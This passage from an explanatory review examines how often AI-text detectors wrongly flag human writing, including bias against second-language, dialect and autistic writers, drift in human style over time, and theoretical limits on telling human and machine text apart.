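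The differences between fields are harder to explain. Pangram flagged 2.1% of the recent chemistry abstracts and 26.6% of those in theology. It flagged none of the 152 older abstracts in political science and theology, so by the same calculation as for Epoch AI's passages, a false-positive rate above about 2% is unlikely for the older prose. Either scholars in these fields now use AI a good deal, or their unaided writing has changed since 2015 in ways that Pangram mistakes for machine text.

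Whether flagging the edited abstracts is an error depends on what counts as "AI-written". Karr and colleagues told Google's Gemini 3 Flash to rewrite each abstract "to sound better and more human-like" and to make at least some changes. Gemini chose many of the words, so a flag may correctly describe the text. Pangram's 64.4% flag rate is its recall if rewritten text counts as machine text, but its rate of wrong accusations if a university permits this much help.

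Karr and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity but conclude that honest editing now carries a higher risk of punishment than evasion. They ran the AI-written versions through a "humaniser", a program that rewrites machine text to get past detectors, and Pangram and GPTZero then missed more than 96% of them. The comparison is fair only where the rules allow rewriting as freely as Gemini did. Karr and colleagues didn't test edits limited to grammar and spelling, which might trigger far fewer flags.

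A "partly AI" verdict would help with edited text if it were reliable, but it was the least reliable verdict on the admissions essays. Newer versions of Pangram may be better. It gave no "partly AI" verdicts to Epoch AI's 495 passages or the 5,000 PNAS abstracts, and both tests used a later version than the admissions study did. However, experienced writers wrote those texts, which may also explain the difference.

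A general-purpose chatbot is a poor substitute for a detector. In a side test, Karr and colleagues used OpenAI's small model GPT-5 Nano to judge the same abstracts. It flagged 46.7% of those from 2013–2015 as AI-written, and practically all of those flags were wrong.

### Writers and lengths missing from the tests

The most favourable results come from tests on writing by novelists, scientists, well-known bloggers and applicants to a competitive graduate programme. None of these independent tests measured false positives on work by schoolchildren or undergraduates, although schools are among the places where a wrong flag can do the most harm. Pangram's developers had only 23,000 pieces of student writing among their 28 million documents, too few to search for hard examples. The table in their report shows the false-positive rate on student writing falling from 0.75% to 0.04%, but according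 to the text, performance did not change.

A detector can also have a low average false-positive rate but a high rate for a small group. If 1% of writers had a style that a detector flagged 20% of the time, they would add only 0.2 percentage points to the overall false-positive rate. Epoch AI's 99 authors might include one such writer or none. Isley and colleagues found no higher rate among international applicants, but their data provide little evidence about dialect or disability.

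Jabarian and Imas also tested few short texts, with only about 160 human passages under 50 words. Among these, Pangram wrongly flagged 1.9% of the Amazon reviews and 2.5% of the restaurant reviews, and GPTZero flagged 3.0% and 3.3%. Neither flagged any short news passages, but there seem to have been only nine. Originality.ai returned no score for some of the short passages. Many social media posts are this short, and at a false-positive rate of 2%, a platform would wrongly flag 20,000 of every million human-written posts.

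The confirmed human texts in all these tests date from 2022 or earlier, because the researchers relied on age as evidence that a person wrote them. To measure how often detectors flag current human writing, researchers could have people write under supervision without access to AI, but none of these studies did.

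## Which human writers are flagged most, and why?

The best-documented group is people who write in English as a second language. In 2023, seven AI-text detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of their short essays and 5% of essays by American schoolchildren, probably because the second-language writers' wording was more predictable. Later tests have had mixed results on whether newer detectors have the same bias. Some free detectors flag tweets in African American English more often than standard-English tweets, but one of them flags most tweets in either variety. An older detector flags posts from autism forums slightly more often than other posts, and nobody has explained why.

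### Seven detectors and 91 essays

Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, collected 91 essays written for the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, from a Chinese education forum. All dated from 2020 or earlier. For comparison, they took 88 essays by US eighth-graders from an older dataset for automated essay scoring. In March 2023 they ran both sets through Originality.ai, GPTZero, ZeroGPT, Sapling, Crossplag, a tool from the education organisation Quill.org, and OpenAI's GPT-2 detector. They then asked ChatGPT to make the TOEFL essays' word choices sound more native and to simplify those of the American essays, and ran the detectors again. These are the average shares flagged:

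| | TOEFL essays | US eighth-grade essays |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 61.2% | 5.2% |
| After ChatGPT changed the word choices | 11.8% | 56.7% |

At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 original TOEFL essays, and all seven flagged 18. If the detectors' errors had been independent, all seven would have flagged about three essays at most (0.612<sup>7</sup> × 91 ≈ 2.9), so they were probably reacting to the same features. The 18 essays had significantly lower perplexity than the rest, and most of the detectors used GPT-2 as their underlying model.

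The word-choice experiment is more convincing for the TOEFL essays than for the American ones. ChatGPT chose some of the words in both sets of rewritten essays, so a flag on a simplified American essay may have been partly right. But the detectors scored the TOEFL essays as *less* likely to be machine-written after ChatGPT had reworked them, so those scores must have depended heavily on vocabulary.

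Liang and colleagues also measured the perplexity of abstracts from 1,574 papers that were submitted before ChatGPT's release and accepted at a 2023 machine-learning conference. Abstracts by authors based in non-English-speaking countries had lower perplexity, even among papers with similar review ratings. The evidence for this difference is fairly weak (*p* = 0.035), and an author's country is only a rough guide to their first language.

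The essay comparison was small. Besides having different first languages, its two groups came from different countries, answered different questions and had prepared for different tests. Any of these other differences could have contributed to the gap.

### Turnitin's reply and later tests

Turnitin, which sells detection software to schools, was not among the seven companies and organisations. The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023) quotes its chief product officer, Annie Chechitelli, as saying that the tool shouldn't have this bias because the company trained it on writing by multilingual students. Quill.org withdrew its detector that summer, saying that generative AI had become too sophisticated to detect. OpenAI also withdrew a detector because of low accuracy, but it was a different one from the GPT-2 detector that Liang and colleagues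 tested.

In October 2023, Turnitin published its own test, *Turnitin's AI detector shows no statistically significant bias against English Language Learners*, by Adamson, a scientist at the company. Adamson objected that the 91 TOEFL essays were all under 150 words, while Turnitin's tool does not assess texts under 300. Adamson sampled up to 2,000 texts for each combination of native or non-native writer and short or long text. Among texts of at least 300 words, native and non-native writers both had false-positive rates slightly above 1%, and the difference was small and not statistically significant.

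A modest bias could still exist. With 2,000 texts in each group and error rates a little above 1%, a difference of less than about 0.7 percentage points would not be significant, so the test could have missed a difference between 1.0% for native writers and 1.6% for non-native writers. Among texts of 150 to 300 words, Adamson found a larger gap between the groups and error rates significantly above 1%. Turnitin's own data partly support Liang and colleagues on short essays.

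Emi (2025), in *How accurate is Pangram AI Detection on ESL?*, writes on Pangram's website that detectors based on perplexity and burstiness often mistake second-language writing for machine text. Pangram has a commercial reason to criticise its rivals' method, but the claim is plausible because a trained classifier, unlike a simple perplexity threshold, can learn from second-language essays.

Independent studies disagree about whether detectors are biased against non-native writers of English. Isley and colleagues found no higher rate of wrong flags among international applicants to a master's programme. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) notes that Liang and colleagues' dataset was small and cites other evidence that carefully developed detectors are not necessarily biased against non-native writers. But Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*,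 cites a study by Stowe and colleagues in which sixteen systems more often labelled essays by learners of English as machine text. *Who Writes What* (2025) found that a writer's level of English and language environment consistently affected detectors' accuracy, while the effects of gender and academic field depended on the detector.

The 61% figure is therefore a poor guide to what a current commercial detector would do with a full-length essay. A smaller bias may well remain in some products, especially on short texts.

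### Vocabulary and grammar

A narrow vocabulary makes second-language writing more predictable, but grammatical mistakes make it less so, and the balance may differ between languages. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) measured entropy, which is closely related to perplexity, in Czech essays. Essays by non-native speakers had higher entropy on average than those of their native peers, the reverse of the English result. This is possibly because Czech words take many different endings, and a language model would give a wrong ending a low probability. A simple predictability test might then flag non-native writers of Czech less often than native ones.

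The largest study of corrected English is *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026). It uses 135,389 documents by non-native writers, mostly academic papers and admissions essays, from the editing company Wordvice, which employs one of the three researchers. Each document came in two versions, before and after a native speaker had edited it. Comparing the two holds the author and subject constant, which Liang and colleagues could not do. The editors corrected grammar, clarity and word choice, and company policy barred them from using AI to rewrite text.

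Park and colleagues ran 13 openly available detectors on both versions. For the 104,752 documents from before 2023, these are some of the shares flagged:

| Detector | How it works | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | Language-model probabilities | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| LastDE+ | Language-model probabilities | 19.5% | 26.4% |
| MAGE | Trained classifier | 21.9% | 8.9% |
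| RADAR | Trained classifier | 75.8% | 70.1% |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | Trained classifier | 92.7% | 94.4% |
| Log-likelihood | Average predictability | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Binoculars | Ratio of two predictability measures | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The extreme rates reflect the set-up more than the detectors. Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5. For the log-likelihood detector, their formula flags any text with a perplexity below e<sup>5</sup>, or about 148. The average scores imply that these documents typically had a perplexity in the twenties, so nearly all of them were far below that cutoff before any editing.

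The Binoculars figure is also doubtful. In Hans and colleagues' original version, machine text has a lower ratio than human text, but Park and colleagues' formula gives a higher AI score to a higher ratio. If Park and colleagues used the same ratio, they applied the detector backwards. The average score would then correspond to a ratio of about 0.91, close to the original cut-off of 0.901, so Binoculars might have flagged many of these documents if used as designed. The GPT-2 detector's 93% may come from reading its scores backwards, as Jabarian and Imas may also have done.

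All four of the simplest predictability measures rose slightly after editing, and rose more in heavily edited documents. Professional correction apparently made the writing more predictable, which fits the higher flag rates from Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+. ChatGPT had the opposite effect on the TOEFL essays, probably because it changed their vocabulary. In a sample of 6,000 Wordvice documents, the editors hardly changed the variety of words, with the ratio of different words to total words going from 0.407 to 0.412.

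MAGE's scores moved in the opposite direction. On its 0-to-1 scale, editing lowered the average score by 0.03 in the most lightly edited fifth of documents and by 0.21 in the most heavily edited fifth. MAGE may have learned to associate some non-native errors or phrasing with machine text. A researcher who pays an editor might therefore be less likely to be wrongly flagged by one detector but more likely to be wrongly flagged by another. For every detector, though, the amount of editing explained no more than about 4% of the variation in score changes.

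Park and colleagues included no documents by native speakers, so their study can't show how much more often detectors flag non-native writers than native ones. They also tested no commercial detectors. Another table in the paper gives different rates for documents described as the same pre-ChatGPT set, such as 88.3% instead of 75.8% for RADAR before editing. For nearly every detector, the rates in both tables change in the same direction after editing.

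### The assignment and the source

Some of the differences between groups may come from what people have to write. Kirichenko argues that a rigid brief, a house style or a website's template can standardise human prose in the same ways a language model does. If second-language writers more often write under such conditions, a detector might seem biased against them when the assignment is causing the flags. This could apply to TOEFL essays, which follow a set format, although the American eighth-graders were also writing for an assessment.

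Kirichenko tested whether the assignment affects scores by having four language models write Russian texts for 45 tasks. Each model received a neutral brief, a strict editorial brief and a brief that told it to avoid typical features of machine text. Four methods scored the texts. The table shows how the average score changed from the neutral brief. Positive numbers mean the texts scored as more machine-like. The rows use different scales, so only the signs can be compared across rows.

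| Method | Strict editorial brief | Brief to avoid machine style |
|---|---|---|
| Index of style features | +3.28 | −1.77 |
| Trained classifier | +0.052 | −0.094 |
| Predictability to a language model | −0.013 | −0.114 |
| Language model as judge | +0.51 | +0.52 |

With the strict brief, the texts scored as more machine-like on the index and the classifier, but the effects on the other two methods were not statistically significant. With the third brief, they scored as slightly more machine-like with the judge and less machine-like on the other three methods. A machine wrote every text, so the methods must have been measuring something besides authorship. But Kirichenko varied the brief only for machines, so the experiment doesn't show how much a strict brief raises a human writer's risk of being flagged.

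The study's 803 human texts, all from before 2022, give some indirect evidence. Kirichenko trained and tested the classifier on 18 different splits of the data. These are the false-positive rates for three genres:

| Human texts | Median rate | Rate in the worst split |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 6.6% | 52.1% |
| Translations | 3.4% | 12.3% |
| News | 1.3% | 6.6% |

Kirichenko labelled only the scientific papers as formal, so the cause could be formality or something else about the genre. The wide range matters more for writers, because a detector could flag few scientists in one test and more than half in another, depending on its training data.

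An unfamiliar source can be enough to get human writing wrongly flagged. As a check, Kirichenko trained a classifier that used only the website or collection each text came from. In the median split, it rated every machine text as more likely to be machine-written than any human text, because the two kinds of text came from different sources. But at the ordinary threshold, it labelled every human text from a source missing from its training data as machine-written. Real detectors use more information, but a writer whose publication or genre is missing from the training data could face a milder form of the same problem.

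Formatting can have a similar effect. All six versions of the classifier that were eligible to judge one machine-written document switched from "machine" to "human" when only its bold markers were removed. The software had treated the bold lines as headings, and without the markers it counted them as prose.

### Dialect, slang and short posts

*BAID*, by Basu and colleagues, covers more kinds of writer than any of these studies. It contains 208,166 human texts, each with a machine-written counterpart, from 41 subgroups defined by traits such as age, ethnicity, dialect and political leaning. Basu and colleagues tested four free detectors and no commercial ones. All three work at Superhuman, which makes the writing assistant Grammarly and so has a commercial interest in how people regard AI-assisted writing.

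The numbers in the paper help to settle which class its recall figures refer to. When human and machine texts are equally common, precision on human text should be:

$$\frac{\text{share of human texts labelled human}}{\text{share of human texts labelled human} + \text{share of machine texts labelled human}}$$

For the detector Desklib on African American English, suppose that the recall of 0.20 is the share of human tweets labelled human. Another table implies that Desklib labelled 34% of the machine versions human. The formula then gives 0.20/(0.20 + 0.34), or 0.37, and the paper reports 0.38. For standard English, the formula and the paper both give 0.74. Recall therefore almost certainly means the share of human texts that a detector recognised as human, and subtracting it from 100% gives the share wrongly flagged:

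| Human texts | Desklib | E5-small | ZipPy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets in African American English | 80% | 29% | 2% |
| Tweets in standard American English | 65% | 3% | 1% |
| Text messages in Singaporean English | 74% | 65% | 2% |
| Essays by Black students | 13% | 71% | 79% |
| Essays by white students | 14% | 79% | 83% |

(The table omits RADAR, the fourth detector. Its recall on tweets in African American English was 0.52, which would make its precision at least 0.34 even if it misclassified every machine tweet, but the paper reports 0.30.)

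Comparing dialect tweets with essays would badly exaggerate the effect of dialect. Desklib flagged 80% of the tweets in African American English and only 14% of white students' essays, a gap of 66 points. But it also flagged 65% of standard-English tweets, so dialect accounts for at most 15 of those points. Tweets are very short and also differ from essays in subject and tone. E5-small had the largest dialect gap, 26 points, even though it was far better on tweets than on essays.

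ZipPy flagged few human tweets only because it labelled nearly every tweet and text message human, including almost all the machine-written versions. It tests how well a text compresses alongside samples of machine writing, which doesn't work on very short texts.

The dialect gap is unlikely to come from predictability, since language models find African American English much less predictable than standard English. It may instead arise because Desklib and E5-small, both trained classifiers, saw few human examples of the dialect. Results on slang support this explanation. Basu and colleagues compared sentences in "Gen Z" slang with standard-English sentences of the same meaning, which rules out subject matter as the cause. Desklib flagged 88% of the slang and 59% of the standard versions, while E5-small flagged 96% and 45%. E5-small also labelled almost all the *machine-written* slang as human.

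The detectors that flagged slang and dialect as machine-written probably did so because the writing was too different from their training data. A trained classifier has only two labels, and an unfamiliar text may get either one. Nobody has confirmed this explanation by adding more slang or dialect to these detectors' training data and testing them again.

Desklib flagged 23% of student essays by English learners and 15% of those by other students, a much smaller gap than Liang and colleagues found. RADAR flagged 37% and 35%, respectively. In the results on human essays, E5-small and ZipPy also flagged English learners more often, but precision figures elsewhere in the paper imply the opposite, so some labels may have been swapped.

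### Differences nobody has explained

Chambers and Kelley compared posts from 13 Reddit forums about autism with posts from 12 general forums that had a similar style, such as long personal stories and requests for advice. In their first comparison, their GPT-2 detector flagged 1.9% of the autism posts and 1.5% of the others. The difference might have come from length, since the autism posts were shorter on average and the detector flagged short posts more often.

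To rule this out, Chambers and Kelley kept only the 33,216 posts of more than 300 words and cut each one to exactly 300. The detector flagged 1.7% of those from autism forums and 1.2% of the rest. That is about five more posts in every thousand, and a larger relative gap than in the first analysis. Perplexity had predicted flags in that analysis but no longer had a detectable effect, and neither did burstiness, word length or sentence length.

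Previous research describes autistic people's language as more repetitive and formulaic than other people's, but also more idiosyncratic, with more invented words and odd phrasing. Repetition would lower perplexity and odd phrasing would raise it, so an average could hide two groups of writers, one flagged as too predictable and the other as too unusual. Chambers and Kelley suggest that idiosyncratic phrasing might explain why perplexity was not lower in the autism forums, but they didn't test this.

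The group labels are also uncertain, because some people who post in autism forums are not autistic and some who post elsewhere are. Chambers and Kelley suspect that this mixing hides part of the true gap, and it would if the forums were otherwise alike. But people in autism forums also write about different subjects, which could produce the gap even if autistic people's style played no part. A better test would have people with and without an autism diagnosis write about the same subjects.

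Different detectors can share the same bias. When Chambers and Kelley tried a second free detector, it returned the same scores as the GPT-2 detector to two decimal places, so it was probably running the same model. A student who used the second tool to contest a false flag from the first would have got the same wrong answer.

In *BAID*, two detectors wrongly flagged blog posts by people in their forties more often than posts by teenagers. The rates were 20% and 8% for Desklib, and 72% and 45% for E5-small. Older bloggers may write more conventional prose or choose different subjects, but Basu and colleagues don't test either explanation.

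Accusations may follow a different pattern from detectors' errors. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of US teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. Yet all four detectors in *BAID* flagged Black students' essays slightly less often than white students' essays. Schools may use other detectors with different biases, or teachers may be quicker to suspect Black students and to believe a flag against them.

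## What happens as human and machine writing keep changing?

AI-text detectors learn what human writing looks like from examples that are getting older. In one simulation, a detector wrongly flagged almost twice as many human sentences written ten years after its training data as sentences written in the same year as that data. At least one large commercial detector seems to have handled the problem so far. People are also picking up some of the words that chatbots use often and avoiding others, though much of the change in published writing probably comes from people using AI to write. If human and machine writing became identical, no detector could tell them apart, but they are still far from identical.

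### A shortage of current human text

Developers need text that they know people wrote, both to train detectors and to test them. Until late 2022, they could assume that people had written nearly everything in print. Researchers now mostly use text from before then, as they did in the tests of commercial detectors. *SlopShape* (2026), a study of commercial blogs, took its 2,250 human posts from web snapshots made between 2008 and 2022.

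Such collections can't grow, and they describe current writing a little less well each year. Machine examples are much easier to replace. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rewrite 100 abstracts soon after the model's release in March 2026, and Pangram labelled 66% of the results as fully human. A new version of Pangram did much better in May, presumably because the company had generated text with GPT-5.4 and trained on it.

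Nobody can generate new human text in this way. Ren and colleagues, who discussed the problem with prominent companies in the field, know of no solution except paying people to write and making sure they don't use AI. But paid writing differs from what people write for their own reasons. *Humanly* (2026) describes a writing tool that records how a document was written. Such a tool could also supply verified human text, but only from people willing to write under observation.

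### Detectors trained on text from 2010

Without current text verified as human, researchers can't directly measure how much a detector worsens as its examples of human writing age. Ren and colleagues therefore supposed that language models had spread in 2010, so that a developer could trust only text from that year or earlier to be human. They trained DistilBERT, a small classifier, on 2,500 human abstracts from 2010 and 2,500 machine-written ones. They then tested it on single sentences from later abstracts, up to 2020, which people had certainly written.

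The classifier mislabelled 14.1% of human sentences from 2010 as machine-written and 26.6% of those from 2020, although no language model had influenced the writers.

The same drift can distort estimates of how much text is machine-generated. A widely used method by Weixin Liang and colleagues estimates the machine-generated share of a collection from its words and short phrases. With 2010 as its reference, it estimated that 2.3% of human-written sentences from 2010 and 15.1% of those from 2020 were machine-generated. A researcher who didn't know that people had written all of them might have reported a sharp rise in AI use.

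These rates are for single sentences and a small model, so they are weak evidence of how often a commercial detector flags a whole essay. The cause of the drift is also uncertain. All the abstracts came from the preprint archive arXiv, where computer science grew quickly during the decade, and the paper doesn't describe matching them by subject. Some of the errors may therefore come from new topics rather than new ways of writing, though the effect on someone whose work is flagged is much the same.

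### Learning from unlabelled text

Ren and colleagues propose updating detectors with the texts they receive in use, even though nobody knows who wrote them. This is called test-time adaptation. Their main version uses positive-unlabelled learning, which needs reliable labels for only one class. When human examples are out of date, the labelled class is machine text, because developers can always generate more of it.

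Suppose a detector receives a batch of 1,000 current sentences. The method works roughly as follows:

1. Language models rewrite current abstracts, which provides a set of known machine sentences.
2. A classifier learns to give these high scores and to give the sentences in the batch low ones. Machine sentences in the batch still tend to score high, because they resemble the known ones.
3. The method estimates the batch's machine share from the highest scores, where it assumes there are no human sentences. If 40% of known machine sentences score above 0.9 and 20% of the batch does, about half of the batch must be machine text.
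4. It sets aside the 500 highest-scoring sentences in the batch, treats the other 500 as human, and trains the classifier again. It then repeats the last two steps.

The reason this can work without any labelled human text is fairly simple. Let *m* be the machine share of the batch, and consider only classifiers that catch all the machine text. The share of the batch that such a classifier flags is:

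$$m + (1-m)\times \text{false-positive rate}$$

Even without knowing *m*, we can tell that the classifier with the fewest flags also has the lowest false-positive rate. Jhawar and Wang's warning about automatic corrections applies less here, because the known machine text gives the method a fixed reference point, which an average score lacks.

The adapted detectors held up better in the simulation. One version used only known machine text and the unlabelled batch, while another also used labelled human text from 2010.

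| Detector | Human sentences from 2010 recognised | Human sentences from 2020 recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, trained on 2010 text | 85.9% | 73.4% |
| Adapted, no labelled human text | 90.2% | 89.8% |
| Adapted, with human text from 2010 | 91.1% | 85.9% |

The last row suggests that old human examples bring back some of the ageing problem. But the version without them was worse at detecting machine text. Ren and colleagues think that detectors may need labelled human writing to perform well on both human and machine text.

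The method also makes assumptions that may fail outside the simulation. The batches were always half machine text, and the known machine sentences came from the same language models as those in the batch. If a batch contained text from an unfamiliar model, the method could learn to treat that text as human. The third step overestimates the machine share if some people write very much like machines. If 4% of human sentences also scored above 0.9, the method would estimate a share of 55% instead of 50% and set aside too many sentences. Ren and colleagues didn't test human and machine writing changing at the same time, or measure errors for different groups of writers. They did test deliberate attempts to evade detection, which defeated ordinary detectors far more often than adapted ones.

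### A commercial detector in 2025

The simulation may exaggerate the problem for large detectors. Ren and colleagues also trained detectors on text from 2020 and applied them to abstracts from 2023 and 2025. The rise in AI use estimated by the ordinary detectors was more than three times as large as the adapted detector's estimate. Pangram's estimate for 2025 was close to the adapted detector's, which suggests that a large, professionally trained model can compensate for several years of drift.

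Nobody knows the true share for 2025, so the two detectors could agree and still be wrong. Both estimates could be too low, because the adapted detector is relatively weak at catching machine text and Pangram missed many of Nakajima and Mizuno's rewritten abstracts. But if drift had caused Pangram to flag a lot of recent human writing, its estimate should have been closer to those of the ordinary detectors.

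Karr and colleagues, however, found that Pangram separated published abstracts from AI-edited versions less well for 2023–2025 (AUROC 0.91) than for 2013–2015 (AUROC 0.98). But some researchers probably used AI to write the recent abstracts, which would make the two versions harder to separate even for a perfect detector.

### Adopting machine style or using a machine

An essay that contains the word "delve" may have been written by a chatbot or by someone who picked up the word from reading chatbots' answers. Flagging it as machine-written would be a false positive in the second case. Pew's counts of words and punctuation can't distinguish the two cases, and neither can most studies of published writing.

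The evidence on scientific papers mostly points to direct use of AI. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) compared more than 37,000 papers on language technology from the two years before and after ChatGPT's release. It also had language models improve 3,000 human-written passages. The papers had changed in broadly the same ways as the edited passages, so the study attributes many of the changes to growing AI use. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that words typical of AI had also become more common in news text, while matched comparison words had not. This doesn't show that journalists changed their own vocabulary.

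*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that the complexity of news articles varied less after ChatGPT's release, but AI adoption did not predict the change. Chatbots may have influenced journalists indirectly, by changing their idea of good style, though something unrelated could also have caused such a small shift.

Unscripted speech is better evidence, because people can't paste a chatbot's words into a live conversation. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues studied such speech in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), and have since extended their data to April 2026. They transcribed 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier had identified as spontaneous. To estimate how common each word ChatGPT favours would have been without ChatGPT, they used other words whose use had followed the same trend before its release.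 Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in 44% more science and technology episodes than estimated. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common and 8 less common.

In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) found a similar pattern in 22 million words from 17 podcasts. Use of their 20 AI-associated words rose by a weighted average of about 23%, while use of synonyms for such words rose by about 3%, which was not statistically significant.

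An experiment by Yakura and colleagues shows how such a change could begin. In a picture-guessing game, 496 people played with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" rather than "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the players described new pictures on their own. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 people noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. The experiment tested memory over minutes rather than months, and people also copy one another's words in conversation.

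The measured changes are much too small to make ordinary human prose look machine-written. In Anderson and colleagues' podcasts, "delve" rose from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words. At the later rate, it would appear about once in every 465 texts of 500 words. Sentence structure and punctuation may matter more to detectors, but these studies counted only words. *How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers* (2025) calls it an open question whether AI-associated words are now just as common in text people write without help.

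Human writing also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analysed the full text of 14,262 papers from a conference on human–computer interaction, from 1982 to 2026. Words became longer and the prose denser, but the shift began before any author could have used a chatbot. Vocabulary also became more varied. Papers shared more phrases with one another from 2021, but the level returned to its historical norm in 2026. A detector's examples of human writing would therefore become outdated even if nobody had adopted machine style.

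If people do adopt the style of machine text, how often their writing is wrongly flagged will depend on the filter. AI-text detectors would flag more human writing as too predictable. An anomaly detector trained on machine text would flag the adopters less often, but people who kept an unusual style or dialect would then be further from the norm than everyone else.

### Avoiding machine style

Some words that chatbots overuse have become less common since people learned to associate them with AI. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) counted words in abstracts submitted to arXiv between 2018 and 2024. Two studies in March and April 2024 publicly identified words such as "intricate" and "realm" as signs of ChatGPT, and use of these words began to fall in April. Use of "significant", which ChatGPT also overuses but which attracts less suspicion, kept rising. Another research group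 attributed the fall in "delve" to the release of GPT-4o, but that model came out in May, after the decline had started. Geng and Trotta think researchers kept using chatbots but removed the notorious words.

In podcasts, use of "delve" eventually fell below its expected level, by 15% in science and technology and by 35% in a sample covering all subjects. If people had only stopped hearing the word from chatbots, its use should have returned to its old level. A fall below that level looks more like people avoiding the word, though Yakura and colleagues also note that later GPT models used "delve" less than people did.

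Evidence about individual writers is mostly anecdotal. TechSpot's *Students are learning to write for AI detectors, not for humans* describes a student who had always written her own work but began running her drafts through AI tools so she could change whatever they might flag. "I revise and revise," a student says in a Techdirt article (2026). According to Times Higher Education's *Fear of being flagged by AI detectors drives stress among students* (2026), three-quarters of UK students who use AI told pollsters they felt stressed about being wrongly flagged. A company that sells student support commissioned the poll. Such stress gives students a motive to change their style, but the poll doesn't show that they do.

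The one small experiment on whether people write differently when they expect a detector found no measurable change. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write opinion pieces with a chatbot and warned 12 of them that a detector would check the results. The two groups' texts had similar vocabulary and sentence structure. Judges picked the warned writer's text as the human one 54% of the time, but the statistical test overstates the evidence because it treated 1,999 judgements of 41 texts as independent. Most participants pasted in the chatbot's text almost unchanged, so the experiment shows little about how people alter their own prose.

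Avoiding an old sign of AI can make human writing more like that of newer models. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses em dashes 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT. A writer who gives up em dashes to avoid suspicion therefore writes more like GPT-6 Astra. *Writers are now deliberately making mistakes* (Pal, 2026) describes another tactic. Deliberate mistakes may get a text past a simple detector, but not past an anomaly filter.

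### The feedback loop

These changes could reinforce one another. A detector might wrongly label some human writing as machine text, and a developer might train the next version on those labels. Writers might also notice which styles get flagged and stop using them. The next collection of text labeled human would then contain fewer examples of those styles, making the version after that even more likely to flag them.

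Retraining on a detector's own labels would not always make its errors worse. Suppose the new detector can recognise a style but can't tell human and machine texts in that style apart. It would best match the old detector's labels by giving every text in that style whichever label the old one gave most often. Desklib flagged 80% of human tweets in African American English and E5-small flagged 29%, so a detector retrained on Desklib's labels could flag all such tweets, while one retrained on E5-small's could flag none.

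The opposite mistake is to include machine text among the human examples. A detector then learns to accept similar writing, which protects some people from wrong flags but lets more machine text through. Ren and colleagues face a related problem in adapting to current text. Some of the abstracts they would ask a language model to rewrite may already be machine-written, in which case the results would be machine versions of machine text.

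Researchers have measured some parts of this loop but not the whole:

| Link in the loop | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Human writing drifts away from a detector's examples | Measured in the simulation with abstracts from 2010 to 2020 |
| People adopt chatbots' words | Measured in speech and in a short experiment, but not in verified unaided writing |
| Writers avoid styles that attract suspicion | Word counts fit this explanation; the evidence on individuals is anecdotal |
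| Wrongly labelled text enters later training sets | Plausible, but no measured rate |
| Retraining increases wrong flags | Not measured in any working detector |

Developers can break the loop by using only text whose origin they know. Pangram's method of retraining on its own mistakes avoids the loop because it uses documents already known to be human, but such documents are becoming scarce.

Some researchers had hoped that original human language would keep future language models from drifting as they trained on more machine text. Yakura and colleagues raise the concern that, if people are absorbing machine style, human language is no longer a reference fully independent of the models.

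### When the two kinds of writing converge

Detection must fail if human and machine writing become the same. Total variation distance, or TV, measures how much they differ. It is the largest difference, across all possible sets of texts, between the chance that a human text belongs to the set and the chance that a machine text does. TV is 1 if the two kinds of writing never overlap and 0 if they are identical.

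A detector in effect chooses a set *S* of texts to call human. Let *H*(*S*) be the share of human texts in that set and *G*(*S*) the share of machine texts. The detector's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, is:

$$\frac{H(S) + 1 - G(S)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{H(S)-G(S)}{2} \;\le\; \frac{1+\mathrm{TV}}{2}$$

The inequality holds because *H*(*S*) − *G*(*S*) can't exceed the largest possible difference. This is the same limit as Schnell's, with the overlap equal to 1 − TV. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) proves a similar bound for AUROC, which can be no higher than ½ + TV − TV²/2:

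| TV | Highest possible accuracy | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 95% | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 87.5% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 59.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

The bound also gives a minimum TV for any accuracy a detector achieves. When Ren and colleagues trained and tested detectors on the same language model, accuracy on single sentences was nearly always above 89%. That accuracy requires a TV of at least about 0.78, so human and machine abstracts were still very different.

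Researchers disagree about whether human and machine writing will converge. The 2023 study estimated that TV was shrinking as language models improved. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) argues that convergence is the goal of training and that detection will work only until models get close enough. Convergence is the goal of the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict human text. Developers then train the model further to give answers that people like, and Anderson and colleagues cite research suggesting that this later stage causes models to overuse certain words.

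Recent models have moved both toward and away from human writing. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the model's overall word use was 19% closer to human writing than its predecessor's. But 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns were still at least twice as common in its articles as in comparable human ones. GPT-6 Astra uses well-known signs of AI writing less often than people do, but Druck found that it writes about what things are *not* 12 times as often.

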